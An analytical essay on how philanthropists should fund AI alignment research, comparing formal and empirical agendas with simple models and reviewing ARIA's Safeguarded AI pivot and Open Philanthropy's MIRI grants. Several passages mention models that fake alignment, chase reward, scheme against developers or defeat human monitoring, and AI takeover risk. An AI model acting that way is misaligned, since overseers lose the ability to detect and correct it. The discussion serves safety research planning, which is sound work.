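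The approach is very sensitive to overoptimistic estimates. If the true chance of preventing 5,000 deaths is 5%, the risky grant is worth half as much as the safe one. Coefficient Giving suspects that its estimates are more often too high than too low, and gives this as a practical reason to prefer lower-risk grants in some cases.

Karnofsky acknowledged that his examples might reflect survivorship bias, but said he had chosen them from a short list of prominent philanthropists. This only partly answers the objection, because the same philanthropists presumably made other risky grants that nobody remembers. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to answer that question and offered $1,500 to get it done.

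As with by-products, small funders can't rely on averages here. If each grant has an independent 2% chance of success, like the foundation's theorem, a funder would need 114 grants for a 90% chance of at least one success. A funder who supports only formal agendas must therefore be prepared for all of them to fail. This matters less if others fund the likelier approaches, since the world needs only one approach to work.

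### Where the next million should go

An illustrative example can bring these ideas together. A funder has $1 million to add to either of two agendas, one formal and one empirical, that share the goal of making advanced AI safe. Each agenda's chance of success follows Kitcher's first curve, with money in place of researchers:

**p(x) = m × (1 − e^(−x/k))**

Here x is the total funding in millions of dollars, and m is the highest chance the agenda could reach with unlimited money. A larger k means slower progress, the opposite of Kitcher's k. An agenda that has received k million dollars has reached about 63% of m.

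The rate at which further money raises the chance of success is the slope of this curve, (m ÷ k) × e^(−x/k).

| | Formal agenda | Empirical agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible chance, m | 10% | 30% |
| k | 2 | 10 |
| Funding so far | $2m | $40m |
| Present chance of success | 6.3% | 29.5% |
| Gain per extra $1m, in percentage points | 1.84 | 0.055 |

The empirical agenda is more than four times as likely to succeed, but each of the first dollars of the new grant helps the formal agenda over thirty times as much. Returns fall a little as the money is spent, and the formal agenda gains about 1.45 points from the full $1 million.

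The table treats the agendas as if the other did not exist. If either would be enough to make AI safe, the formal agenda adds something only when the empirical one fails. Assuming that their successes are independent, the funder multiplies each rate by the other agenda's chance of failure:

**formal: 1.84 × 70.5% = 1.30 points per $1m**

**empirical: 0.055 × 93.7% = 0.051 points per $1m**

The two agendas' successes may not be independent. If the formal agenda could work only where the empirical one also worked, it would contribute nothing to the goal. If it could work only where the empirical one failed, its contribution would be the full 1.84. Kitcher made that last assumption to simplify the algebra, and it makes diversification look better. The funder most needs to know how often the empirical agenda would fail in the cases where the formal one succeeds. If it would fail in 10% of those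 cases, the formal agenda's rate is 0.18, which is still higher than the empirical agenda's.

If successes are independent, the two rates become equal once the formal agenda has about $8.5 million. The funder should therefore start dividing the money again after giving the formal agenda another $6.5 million, rather than moving everything into formal research. The empirical agenda would still have received most of the total.

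By-products add to each agenda's rate. If both agendas produce by-products worth 0.5 points for every $1 million, the rates rise to 1.80 and 0.55, and the gap between them stays at 1.25. Equal by-products can help justify spending on alignment at all, but they don't affect the choice between the two agendas. To reverse the ranking, the empirical agenda's by-products would have to be worth at least 1.25 points more per $1 million than the formal agenda's.

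In the foundation's earlier comparison, reaching the goal was worth 300 units, so each percentage point was worth 3 units and the 1.25-point difference would be worth about 3.7. That is more than twice the 1.6 units at which Ben valued all the by-products of the certification system, before anyone discounted them. By-products matter much more when the agendas overlap completely. The formal agenda then contributes nothing to the goal, and the empirical agenda's advantage is only 0.055 points, or about 0.16 units, which a modest piece of useful software could offset.

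By-products can also overlap. If two formal teams each build a proof-checking library, the second is worth less because engineers already have the first. By-products can also fail together, for example if nobody outside the field reads its papers. Ten grants with an expected return of 1.2 units each have an expected total of 12 units, provided each estimate already allows for duplication. But the actual total may be close to zero if all ten depend on the same few users, so the second portfolio argument needs the same check for shared failures as the first.

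### How fragile the result is

The formal agenda wins easily with these numbers, and a funder should be suspicious of that. The following rates all assume independent successes.

| Change to the example | Formal, points per $1m | Empirical, points per $1m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 0.051 |
| Formal m is 1%, not 10% | 0.13 | 0.055 |
| Empirical k is 40, not 10 | 1.49 | 0.26 |
| Both of the above | 0.15 | 0.27 |
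| Formal k is 0.3, not 2 | 0.030 | 0.049 |

The ranking stays the same if we change only one assumption, either by cutting the formal agenda's ceiling tenfold or by assuming much slower progress in the empirical agenda, which leaves more to accomplish there with new funding. Making both changes reverses the ranking. Each change is plausible, because people who have worked on ARC's theory put its chance of success anywhere from about 0% to 20%, and nobody has measured k for any alignment agenda.

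The last row shows that a small field can be crowded. With k at 0.3, the first $2 million would have bought nearly everything that money could buy, perhaps because only a few people can do the work. For any amount already spent, the rate is highest when k equals that amount. The example gives the formal agenda a k of 2 and past funding of $2 million, so it happens to use the most favourable value. A funder cannot tell from neglect alone whether more money would speed up a field.

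The shape of the curve matters too. Kitcher considered a second one, in which progress is slow until an approach has a critical mass of researchers:

**p(x) = m × (3(x/K)² − 2(x/K)³)**

K is the funding at which the agenda reaches its ceiling, m. If m is 10% and K is $20 million, an agenda with $2 million has a 0.28% chance of success. More money at first adds 0.27 percentage points per $1 million, before any allowance for overlap, but the average gain over the next $18 million is 0.54 points, twice the initial rate. A funder who makes small grants and waits for signs of progress might therefore give up on such an agenda too early. Kitcher saw the same problem among researchers, because one person who switches to a neglected method may achieve little alone. He suggested that laboratory directors could solve it by moving a whole team at once.

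Claiming to need critical mass is also a convenient excuse for asking for more money after poor results. A team that makes this claim should be able to say what a larger group would do that the present one can't.

### Would mainstream methods fail together?

The value of a formal agenda as a backup depends on whether mainstream methods would fail together. If they failed independently, using many of them would give good protection. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated, in which case using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

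Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that mainstream approaches are in fact highly correlated, and his 20–30% chance that they break down is a chance that they do so more or less together. He divides most current alignment research into three kinds:

- Some researchers try to influence how a model generalises from its training to new situations. Capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the details. In that case all of this work would fail for the same reason.
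- Others try to monitor and restrain models that might misbehave. These methods stop working when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even after someone has pointed it out to them.
- Others try to detect misalignment. Detection gives a warning, but developers would still need one of the other two kinds of method to fix the problem.

Christiano thinks ARC's methods would probably work even if capable models always learned to chase reward, because developers could train a model on predictions about situations they cannot test. If he is right, many of ARC's successes would come where mainstream methods fail, and a funder should use a figure nearer to 1.84 than to zero. This is the strongest argument for including a formal agenda in a portfolio, and it doesn't depend on by-products. It also applies beyond ARC, because Christiano says the most ambitious attempts to work out what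 happens inside neural networks are similar bets, though he considers ARC's more likely to succeed.

Dung and Mai offer some independent support. They checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail, such as a sudden jump in AI abilities or a model that learns early on to pretend to be aligned. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: training a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another AI's ratings, or on the answers of a weaker supervisor. Five of the seven conditions might make all three fail.

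The comparison is a set of judgements that Dung and Mai call highly exploratory. They also count failure conditions without estimating how likely each one is. Three techniques could share five failure conditions and still be safe if none of the five ever arises. But the comparison shows that a long list of methods may offer less protection than its length suggests. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest.

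Such a technique doesn't have to be formal. They found that two other approaches compensate for each other's weaknesses. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty. Together these would avoid nearly all of the seven conditions with moderate overhead, but nobody has yet shown that they can be combined in practice. A formal agenda has to compare well with pairs like this to be chosen as the backup.

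The seven techniques also included Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals of its own. Its designers want principled guarantees of safety, which makes it the closest of the seven to a formal agenda. It avoided most of the technical weaknesses, but Dung and Mai expect it to perform much worse than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies that fear falling behind would have good reason not to use it.

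### The danger of doing it badly

That commercial weakness leads to the main objection to the argument from correlated failure, which is that mainstream methods may be good enough and the likelier danger may be that companies apply them carelessly. Christiano, as noted earlier, accepts this as one of the main arguments against work like ARC's. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, calls risk "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks international cooperation and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%.

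Under Christiano's estimates, either the breakdown of existing methods or poor implementation could be the larger source of AI takeover risk. He says his overall probability of a takeover is similar to his 20–30% chance that existing methods break down, but that this is partly a coincidence. If both probabilities are 25% and 60% of breakdowns end in a takeover, breakdowns account for 15 of the 25 percentage points of takeover risk and poor implementation for the other 10. If only 20% of breakdowns end in a takeover, because people usually find a new method in time or agree to stop, breakdowns account for 5 points and poor implementation for 20.

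A second safety method gives little protection against carelessness. A company that won't pay to use a cheap method properly is unlikely to pay for an expensive one, and ARC's method might double the cost of making a model. The two agendas can fail together even if they rest on completely different theories, because they depend on the same companies. In the worked example, this would reduce the formal agenda's contribution towards zero. When ARC estimates how often its method would succeed where others fail, it should count only cases in which developers would use it.

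The next philanthropic grant should not necessarily go to mainstream research, because AI companies already have the money and staff to improve the methods they use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that the company prioritizes research areas with empirical support, which leaves the more speculative areas to others. In 2016, Open Philanthropy advised hesitating before funding anything that seemed a natural fit for another funder. If the problem is that companies don't try hard enough, a grant for regulation or outside inspection might do more than either research agenda. That option belongs in the comparison as the best alternative use of the money.

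Christiano thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, and a little into the most promising fundamentally new methods. Someone can agree that implementation is the larger danger and still think the next dollar should go to ARC, because so many people already work on the rest.

Estimates of the mainstream's chance of success vary widely, and the value of a backup varies with them. Transformer reports that in January 2026 Dalrymple, who drew up the original plan for Safeguarded AI, cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. But one reader of *Returning to ARC* replied to Christiano that no current alignment technique had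 any real prospect of working on much more capable systems.

In the worked example, the formal agenda's rate would fall from 1.30 to 0.18 if the empirical agenda had a 90% chance of success, and rise to about 1.75 if it had a 5% chance. The optimists have the better recent record, since several researchers who expected alignment to be very hard have found current models easier to direct than they feared. But Leike told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because today's models are not really superhuman. Christiano, too, would expect mainstream methods to work under these conditions, so the good results so far are weak evidence about whether those methods will later fail together.

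More studies of the same kind may not settle the matter. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor is not scheming against its developers. The papers may share methods, assumptions and reviewers' blind spots, so a reader who treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident. A formal result could provide a separate check, but only if it does not depend on the assumption in doubt. If the theorem uses the same inadequate definition of scheming as the ten papers, funding both does not protect against that error.

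## Telling a sound by-product case from an excuse

By-products can justify an agenda that will probably miss its goal, but they are also the easiest defence for a disappointed team. After three years on almost any project, the researchers will have learned new skills, published papers and coined a term that other people repeat. A team can list these things whether the work went well or badly, so the list gives a funder no reason to choose one project over another.

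By-products are good evidence for an agenda when poor agendas seldom produce them. Suppose a reviewer thinks an agenda is equally likely to have been a good or a bad choice. If 98% of good choices and 95% of bad ones can show trained people, papers and an interesting concept after three years, learning that this agenda can show them raises the chance that it was a good choice from 50% to only 50.8%. But if outside engineers use a team's software in 30% of the good cases and 5% of the bad ones, learning of such use raises the chance from 50% to 86%.

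### Four tests

**Did the team name the by-product beforehand?** A team that names its by-product afterwards can choose the best of many results. If each of 20 possible by-products has an independent 5% chance of turning out impressive, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. A team that named one of them in its proposal had only a 5% chance of being right. An unexpected by-product can be as valuable as an expected one, and an evaluator should count it among the grant's results, but it is weaker evidence that the team will produce another.

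One test of a by-product case is whether anyone outside the group has used the result. Former colleagues don't count as outsiders, nor do people paid by the same funder to use it. A reviewer can ask a user to describe one thing they did differently because of the result. The answer "nothing yet" counts little against the by-product case a year after a theorem appears, but much more after ten years.

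**Does the direct-purchase comparison favour the agenda?** This comparison means asking how much of the by-product the same money would buy if the funder spent it on that by-product directly. Suppose the backers of a $3 million agenda defend it by pointing to six researchers it will train, and a fellowship elsewhere trains one for $150,000. The funder could get six trained researchers for:

**6 × $150,000 = $0.9 million**

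That defence covers $0.9 million of the grant, so the goal must justify the other $2.1 million. If the funder would pay $1 billion to reach the goal, the grant has to raise the chance of reaching it by at least 0.21 percentage points. Without the training, the grant would have to raise that chance by 0.3 points, so the by-product reduces the required increase by 30%.

The $0.9 million is an upper limit, since a funder who wouldn't pay $150,000 for a trained researcher should use a lower figure. It also assumes that both kinds of training are equally good and that the fellowship has room for six more people. If training on a hard theoretical problem makes people twice as useful as the fellows, the training covers $1.8 million. If the fellowship could take six more people only at $250,000 each, it covers $1.5 million. If two of the six would have entered the field anyway, the figure falls to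 $0.6 million, unless a third of the fellows would have too.

One test of a by-product case is whether the backers would have accepted it at the start. Suppose the team had asked for $3 million to train six people, with a small chance of a theorem as a bonus. A funder that would have refused that request should not later use the same argument to call the grant a success, unless it can give a good reason for changing its mind, such as new evidence that trained researchers are very scarce.

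A by-product can fail one of these tests and still be worth funding. The direct-purchase comparison matters most because it gives a monetary figure. The other tests mainly help a reviewer decide how far to trust the claims behind that figure.

### When one project seems best at everything

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis (2016) imagines Oliver arguing that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, and Oliver then says that donating to the opera is also the best way to promote that.

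Eleanor has reason to be suspicious, because the best option by one standard is seldom the best by another, even when the standards are related. People who serve fast tend to be good at tennis, but the fastest server is not the best player. If two rankings of 20 research agendas were unrelated, the top agenda in one would have a 5% chance of being top in the other. A positive correlation between the rankings would raise that chance, but usually not enough to make a match likely. So when someone who chose an agenda for its chance of making AI safe finds that it is also the best way to train researchers, bias is a likely explanation.

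Lewis also says that one symptom of this bias is accepting an important new consideration and carrying on exactly as before. In one of his examples, people become convinced that the far future matters most and then conclude that the animal charities they already supported are the best way to improve it. If the far future were their real reason, they should at least switch to the animal charities with the largest effects on it, but they usually recommend the same ones as before.

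A funder can look for the same sign in research. If a team now defends its agenda by pointing to the people it trains, it should be taking more students and choosing problems that teach them more. If nothing about the work has changed, training is probably not why the team is doing it.

Lewis's warning is less useful against modest claims. Oliver says the opera is *best* for human welfare, but a by-product can help justify a grant merely by being good, as the proof-checking software did for the foundation's certification system. Convergence is also unsurprising when there are only two or three options, or when one quality serves both purposes. A clear definition, for example, helps a team with its own proofs and makes its work easier for outsiders to use. And as Lewis points out, Oliver could be biased and still be right. A reviewer who notices a suspicious convergence should therefore make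 the direct-purchase comparison before rejecting the by-product case.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied the related problem of how to tell whether scientists are improving a theory or only protecting it. Karl Popper had argued that an intellectually honest person states in advance what would make them give up their position. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, replied that scientists often keep a theory after an observation contradicts it, and that this can be reasonable. Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's theory of gravity, but physicists rejected the theory only when Einstein had a better one.

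Lakatos therefore judged a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. According to PhilPapers' *Imre Lakatos*, each programme has a hard core of laws that its scientists will not give up and a protective belt of other assumptions that they can revise. When a prediction fails, they change something in the belt. The programme is progressive if these changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain away the failures.

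Twice in the nineteenth century, astronomers kept Newton's laws and explained a planet's unexpected orbit by supposing that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They did this first for Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. Some of them later did the same for Mercury, proposing a planet near the Sun that they named Vulcan, but they never found it. The two explanations looked equally reasonable at first, and astronomers could tell which one was progress only by searching for the planets.

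Lakatos's standard is a good way to judge how a team responds to trouble. When David Matolcsi objected that some facts inside a neural network have no explanation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) could have said that its theory was never meant to cover them. Paul Christiano instead committed ARC to explaining everything in settings such as chess. That was an improvement by Lakatos's standard because it gave critics more ways to prove ARC wrong, though ARC still has to produce the explanations.

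The standard fits formal alignment less well in other ways. Lakatos was interested in predictions about the world, and a mathematician can prove new theorems for decades without making any. A team may look progressive because its theory keeps growing, even though nobody is getting closer to a safe AI. The team can also easily choose its hard core afterwards, and assign whatever it has abandoned to the protective belt.

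Lakatos set no time limit either, because he thought that a degenerating programme might recover. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that under such a standard, a scientist would never have to stop. Lakatos later replied that people may stick with a degenerating programme if they are honest about the risk, but that research foundations should refuse to fund it. That is sensible, since few groups stop voluntarily, as MIRI did when it gave up its main research push in 2020. Physicists also had nothing better than Newton's theory to use until they had Einstein's, but a funder doesn't need to wait for a rival theory because it can always spend its money on something else.

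### By-products that nobody could have named

Basic research has the most trouble passing these tests, because its by-products can be impossible to predict in a grant proposal. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had found a military use for number theory and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. In 1977 three computer scientists used it to invent RSA, an encryption method that armies, banks and websites came to rely on. In the 1960s the microbiologist Thomas Brock studied bacteria from Yellowstone's hot springs. An enzyme from one of them later made it practical to copy DNA quickly, which changed medicine and criminal investigation.

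The direct-purchase comparison would not have helped, because a funder can't order something nobody has thought of. Even when a funder knows roughly what it wants, paying for it directly may not work. Turing needed his imaginary machine for a proof, and the proof determined how exact the machine had to be. If someone had paid him to invent a useful concept, he would have had no such standard. A difficult goal can also attract people who would never apply to a training scheme. In these cases the by-product depends on somebody sincerely trying to reach the goal, so a funder who told the team to forget the goal and maximise by-products would get fewer of them.

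This argument supports funding some basic research, but it gives little reason to fund any particular project, because it applies equally well to all of them. A funder in 1940 who expected pure mathematics to become useful had no special reason to pick number theory over a branch that is still useless.

A funder can test whether formal research generally produces useful by-products by listing grants in advance and tracing what came of every one, though this can't settle the claim for a single project. In the meantime, it could reserve a fixed share of its budget for theory, perhaps 10%, and choose among applicants by the quality of the people and the problems. No single team could then avoid review by citing the history of science.

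For AI safety, the reserved share should probably be small. RSA relies on a theorem that Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century, and two hundred years is too long to wait for a by-product meant to help with the arrival of advanced AI. Teams can also usually name something in advance, such as which other researchers are likely to want a theorem, even if they can't predict the theorem itself.

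### Should agent foundations make predictions?

Researchers have argued about these issues in agent foundations, which has produced many theorems and very few testable predictions. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defends using almost entirely mathematical methods to study agents, even though agents are a real phenomenon. Altair finds it hard to imagine an experiment that would help. Nobody can experiment on very powerful agents because they don't exist yet, and Altair thinks current AI models do not show the behaviour in question. On this view, researchers already have enough information about agents and need to understand it better. Altair's main precedent is the theory of computation, much of which mathematicians worked out before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

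One reader replied that the theory should describe the agents we already have. Humans and some AI models are fairly intelligent and sometimes pursue goals, and anyone can easily test the models. If the theory describes neither, we have little reason to expect it to describe the first dangerous AI. The reader added that mathematics can't settle how much a particular system behaves like an agent, because that is a question of fact. Another reader compared the field to string theory, which critics attack for studying energies far beyond the reach of any experiment.

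The first critic also saw survivorship bias in the famous cases of elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world. A defender answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thinking from first principles has given science some of its most valuable ideas, including relativity and information theory. The critic replied that those ideas lasted because scientists tested them.

How far Turing's work supports formal alignment research depends on what he was trying to do. Altair wrote that Turing worked out the theory of computation in order to build better computers. A reader who remembered Andrew Hodges's biography objected that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and Altair admitted to being unsure. If Altair is right, Turing is a precedent for reaching a practical goal by thought alone. If the reader is right, as the history of Hilbert's programme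 suggests, the usefulness of Turing's theory was a by-product. His work would then support basic research in general, but would be little evidence on whether people who want to make AI safe can do it without experiments.

Altair's replies narrowed the disagreement. Altair wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and intends to apply it as soon as it makes strong claims. After a little over three years there was no such theory, and Altair would not be surprised to need a few more years. Another researcher in the discussion had predicted from related ideas that language models would be reasonably good, without extra training, at continuing sequences generated according to Solomonoff's theory of induction. Apparently they are, though the researcher called the connection very loose.

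Altair is still choosing definitions and so has nothing to test. The lack of predictions therefore doesn't show that Altair's own project has failed, but it does mean that outsiders can't tell whether it is succeeding. For the field as a whole, this excuse is becoming less convincing, because Soares and Fallenstein set out MIRI's agenda in 2014 and the theory still explains very little about the AI systems built since then.

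Altair says the entire purpose of the work is to reduce the risk from AI in practice, and it never asks for credit for by-products. A funder should take that at face value and ask by what date the theory should predict something about an existing model. If the funder would rather support the field for results like logical induction, it should apply the four tests to those results.

### Safeguarded AI's change of goal

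Britain's Safeguarded AI programme is a harder case, because ARIA has openly replaced much of its original goal. According to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), it planned to spend £59 million over four years on a "gatekeeper" AI that would let other AI systems act only within limits that people had agreed. ARIA's example of where this could be used was balancing the British electricity grid, which cost £7 billion in 2022/23. By the end of the programme, Dalrymple wanted a proof-checked AI system to do better than existing methods in at least one such narrow field.

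His larger goal was for the world to use the most powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers. He modelled this as a game between two rivals, who each choose either gatekeepers ("safe design") or unrestricted AI ("mainstream"). A score of 1 means winning the race with unrestricted AI that turns out to be aligned, and 0 means a catastrophic accident. He assumed that the chance of an accident is 50% with mainstream AI and 0.6% with safe design. He also assumed that both sides would have to accept the restrictions for ten years, during which AI would produce about 17% of the economic returns it could without them. The table gives one player's expected score.

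| | Rival chooses safe design | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| **Player chooses safe design** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Player chooses mainstream** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by copying the other. If the rival chooses safe design, doing the same yields 0.66, against 0.51 for choosing mainstream. If the rival chooses mainstream, safe design yields only 0.08, against 0.28 for mainstream. Working gatekeepers would therefore make an agreement possible, but governments and companies would still have to reach one. Dalrymple hoped a scientific consensus would bring them to do so.

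The agreement also depends on how dangerous mainstream AI is. With Dalrymple's other assumptions unchanged, the advantage of matching a cautious rival disappears once the chance of an accident falls from his 50% to about 34%. Below that, each side does better by choosing mainstream AI whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both chose safe design. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), Dalrymple put the chance of an AI catastrophe at less than 5%. If the accident risk that matters for his model is close to that, the original plan could not have worked in 2026 even with perfect mathematics. He reached much the same conclusion in the interview. He still thought the technology was feasible, but said international coordination was not, partly because China was trying to make its own advanced chips and partly because governments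 and companies did not agree that the danger was very high.

ARIA began to change the programme before that interview. In June 2025 it published a call for proposals for a machine-learning organisation to adapt leading AI models to write the mathematical descriptions and find the proofs. According to ARIA's funding page, the winner would be a non-profit and receive £18 million, and ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. In November it cancelled the award. Dalrymple's reason, given in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), was that AI had improved faster than he expected and ordinary models would soon have many of the necessary abilities "by default". He had told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the teams. The chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

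ARIA then dropped its next round of funding for applications such as power grids. It had wanted to show companies a safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA explains on its programme page that this plan relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and that events had falsified that hypothesis.

Nora Ammann took over as director and published a new plan in May 2026. She moved the £18 million to software tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write programs along with machine-checked proofs that the programs are correct. The second reason she gave for the change was that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

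| | 2024 plan | May 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | AI that acts only behind a verified gatekeeper | Tools for producing verified software and other systems |
| How it would reduce the danger | The world agrees to use powerful AI only in this way | The systems society relies on become harder to attack |
| Machine learning | £18m for one organisation | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
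| First applications | Fields such as power grids, supply chains and clinical trials | Cybersecurity |

### What the tests show about Safeguarded AI

The tools pass the test of being named beforehand, because Dalrymple's first plan listed a shared language and platform for models and proofs as one of its three demonstrations. He also wrote about making society more resilient to rogue AI. Cybersecurity fails the test, because his long list of possible applications included medical devices and spacecraft but not secure software.

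Nobody outside the programme seems to have used the tools yet. Dalrymple said in the interview that the work so far was mostly theory and that the first useful tools should be ready at the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish. ARIA has funded eight cybersecurity projects, including work that would protect code on millions of Android devices. These teams may be the first users, but ARIA is paying them, so their use would be weak evidence of demand.

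The direct-purchase comparison has different results for the security projects and the tools. The projects are already direct purchases. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds secure software, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that tries to break into it. If the software withstands those attempts, ARIA will have what it paid for. HACMS, an American defence programme, set a good precedent about a decade ago when it put verified software into a helicopter and the software withstood sustained attacks.

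The tools are harder to justify in this way. Ammann describes them as long-term bets, while the security teams apply what AI can already do. If those teams succeed with existing proof software such as Lean, their success doesn't help justify the new tools. Suppose the tools cost £30 million, and eight teams with £3 million each would save a quarter of their budgets by using them. That would save £6 million, and the benefits to later users would have to justify the other £24 million. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people after the programme ends. She may be right, but nothing that happens before the end of 2027 could show that she is wrong. ARIA could fix this by saying now how many people it expects to be using the tools without its funding by, say, 2029.

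Dalrymple's reason for cancelling the machine-learning award, that AI companies were going to develop the machine learning anyway, may also apply to better proof tools. Ammann answers that today's proof software suits human mathematicians and would work poorly for thousands of AI agents running in parallel. That is a fair answer for now, but companies have commercial reasons to solve the same problem.

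The by-products may also cause harm. Dalrymple suggested in November 2025 that AI companies could use the open-source tools to train their next models in formal reasoning. This would help the tools spread, but it could also make the models more capable.

ARIA probably would not have accepted the new case at the start. It presented the £59 million as a new path to AI safety, and a proposal for proof tools and secure software might have looked like a sequel to HACMS. But ARIA has given a reason for changing its mind. AI has become much better at cyberattacks, so verified software is worth more in 2026 than it was in 2024.

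Lewis's warning applies to the tools more than to anything else in the programme. ARIA first wanted them for gatekeepers and now wants them for cybersecurity, while Dalrymple hopes that well-behaved AIs will use them to prove things to one another and unite against rogue ones. It is a little suspicious that the same tools are the right investment for all three purposes. But a general way of checking proofs would have many uses, and ARIA did change its behaviour when its beliefs changed. It cancelled a large award five months after advertising it, which people protecting a favourite project seldom do. ARIA's case is weaker because the £18 million stayed in the programme. ARIA explained why the tools were a better use of the money than the machine-learning organisation, but that doesn't show they were the best use.

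The new plan looks progressive so far by Lakatos's standard, because it makes a new claim that could turn out to be false, since the attacking team may break into the verified software.

The change is therefore an honest revision, because ARIA stopped the machine-learning work for a clear reason and before paying for most of it. It is also a promotion, because ARIA moved the tools from one of three demonstrations to the centre of the programme and added cybersecurity as a new goal. ARIA says its core mission is the same, but an evaluator should record the 2024 goal of deploying powerful AI only behind gatekeepers as missed, mostly because of politics and timing. The new plan should be judged by what Ammann promised in May 2026. She also wrote that ARIA will keep revising what counts as ambitious as AI improves. That is sensible in such a fast-moving field, but if ARIA's main achievement at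 the end of 2027 is something neither plan mentioned, an excuse will be much harder to rule out.

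## A worked case: Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI about $14.6 million in general support, although it doubted from the beginning that MIRI's research would do much to make AI safe. Open Philanthropy published a long explanation of the first grant and many of the reviews behind it, so outsiders can follow that decision more closely than most. Its explanations became much shorter as the grants grew.

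### The 2016 review

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months and received five, all in highly reliable agent design (HRAD). Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student gave outside opinions. The fifth result was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the whole HRAD agenda might make AI safer.

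At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection leaned towards work by newer staff. A larger grant would have paid for new hires, so this work was a better guide to the value of extra funding than MIRI's most famous papers, though a worse guide to the quality of MIRI as a whole.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows that the reviewers disagreed widely about how hard the work was. One paper dealt with software that must check a new version of itself before installing it. Gödel's theorems limit what such software can prove about itself, but Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a tool for reasoning about a long chain of programs, each of which checks proofs about the next. The outside reviewer guessed that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. Another paper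 was about learning to make predictions when the correct answers arrive late. One reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive its main results in a day or two, while a second thought an expert could do it in a couple of weeks. The second reviewer also found gaps in the proof, for which MIRI later published clarifications.

The mathematics was difficult, but that did not convince the advisers that the work mattered for safety. One found the self-checking paper about as promising as other AI safety research. Another was impressed by its technique but called it less promising than usual, because real AI systems would probably not reason by proving theorems.

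The advisers thought the results, taken together, were about what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. They also agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and, less confidently, that MIRI's agenda had little potential compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It therefore decided against a grant of about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead.

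### How much the reviews could show

MIRI had warned Open Philanthropy that the reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the unfavorable reviews were very weak evidence about the research's quality. Suppose a reviewer has an 85% chance of being unimpressed by good research of this kind and a 95% chance of being unimpressed by poor research. A funder who starts out thinking the research has a 50% chance of being good should lower that only to 47% if a reviewer is unimpressed, but raise it to 75% if a reviewer is impressed.

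Before the reviews, Soares (2016, *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*) estimated an 8% chance that outside reviewers would rate the paper on late answers "good" and a 10% chance that they would rate the self-checking paper "good". Afterwards, MIRI (2016) said that the reviews mostly matched these forecasts, which Soares had made with low confidence. But the self-checking paper did much better than he expected, and one reviewer said the proof did not establish the result on late answers, although Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called that result incorrect. The reviewers were evidently responding to differences between the papers, so their opinions were more informative than the warning suggests.

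Soares agreed that the paper on late answers was no great achievement by itself. It was valuable because its method conflicted with that of another of the papers, on "inductive coherence". That paper gave a way to assign probabilities consistent with logical relationships, so that the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 100%. The paper on late answers gave a way to assign probabilities that match observed patterns, so that a distant digit of π is considered as likely to be a 5 as a 3. The obvious methods for doing these two things did not work together, and the attempt to combine them led to logical induction.

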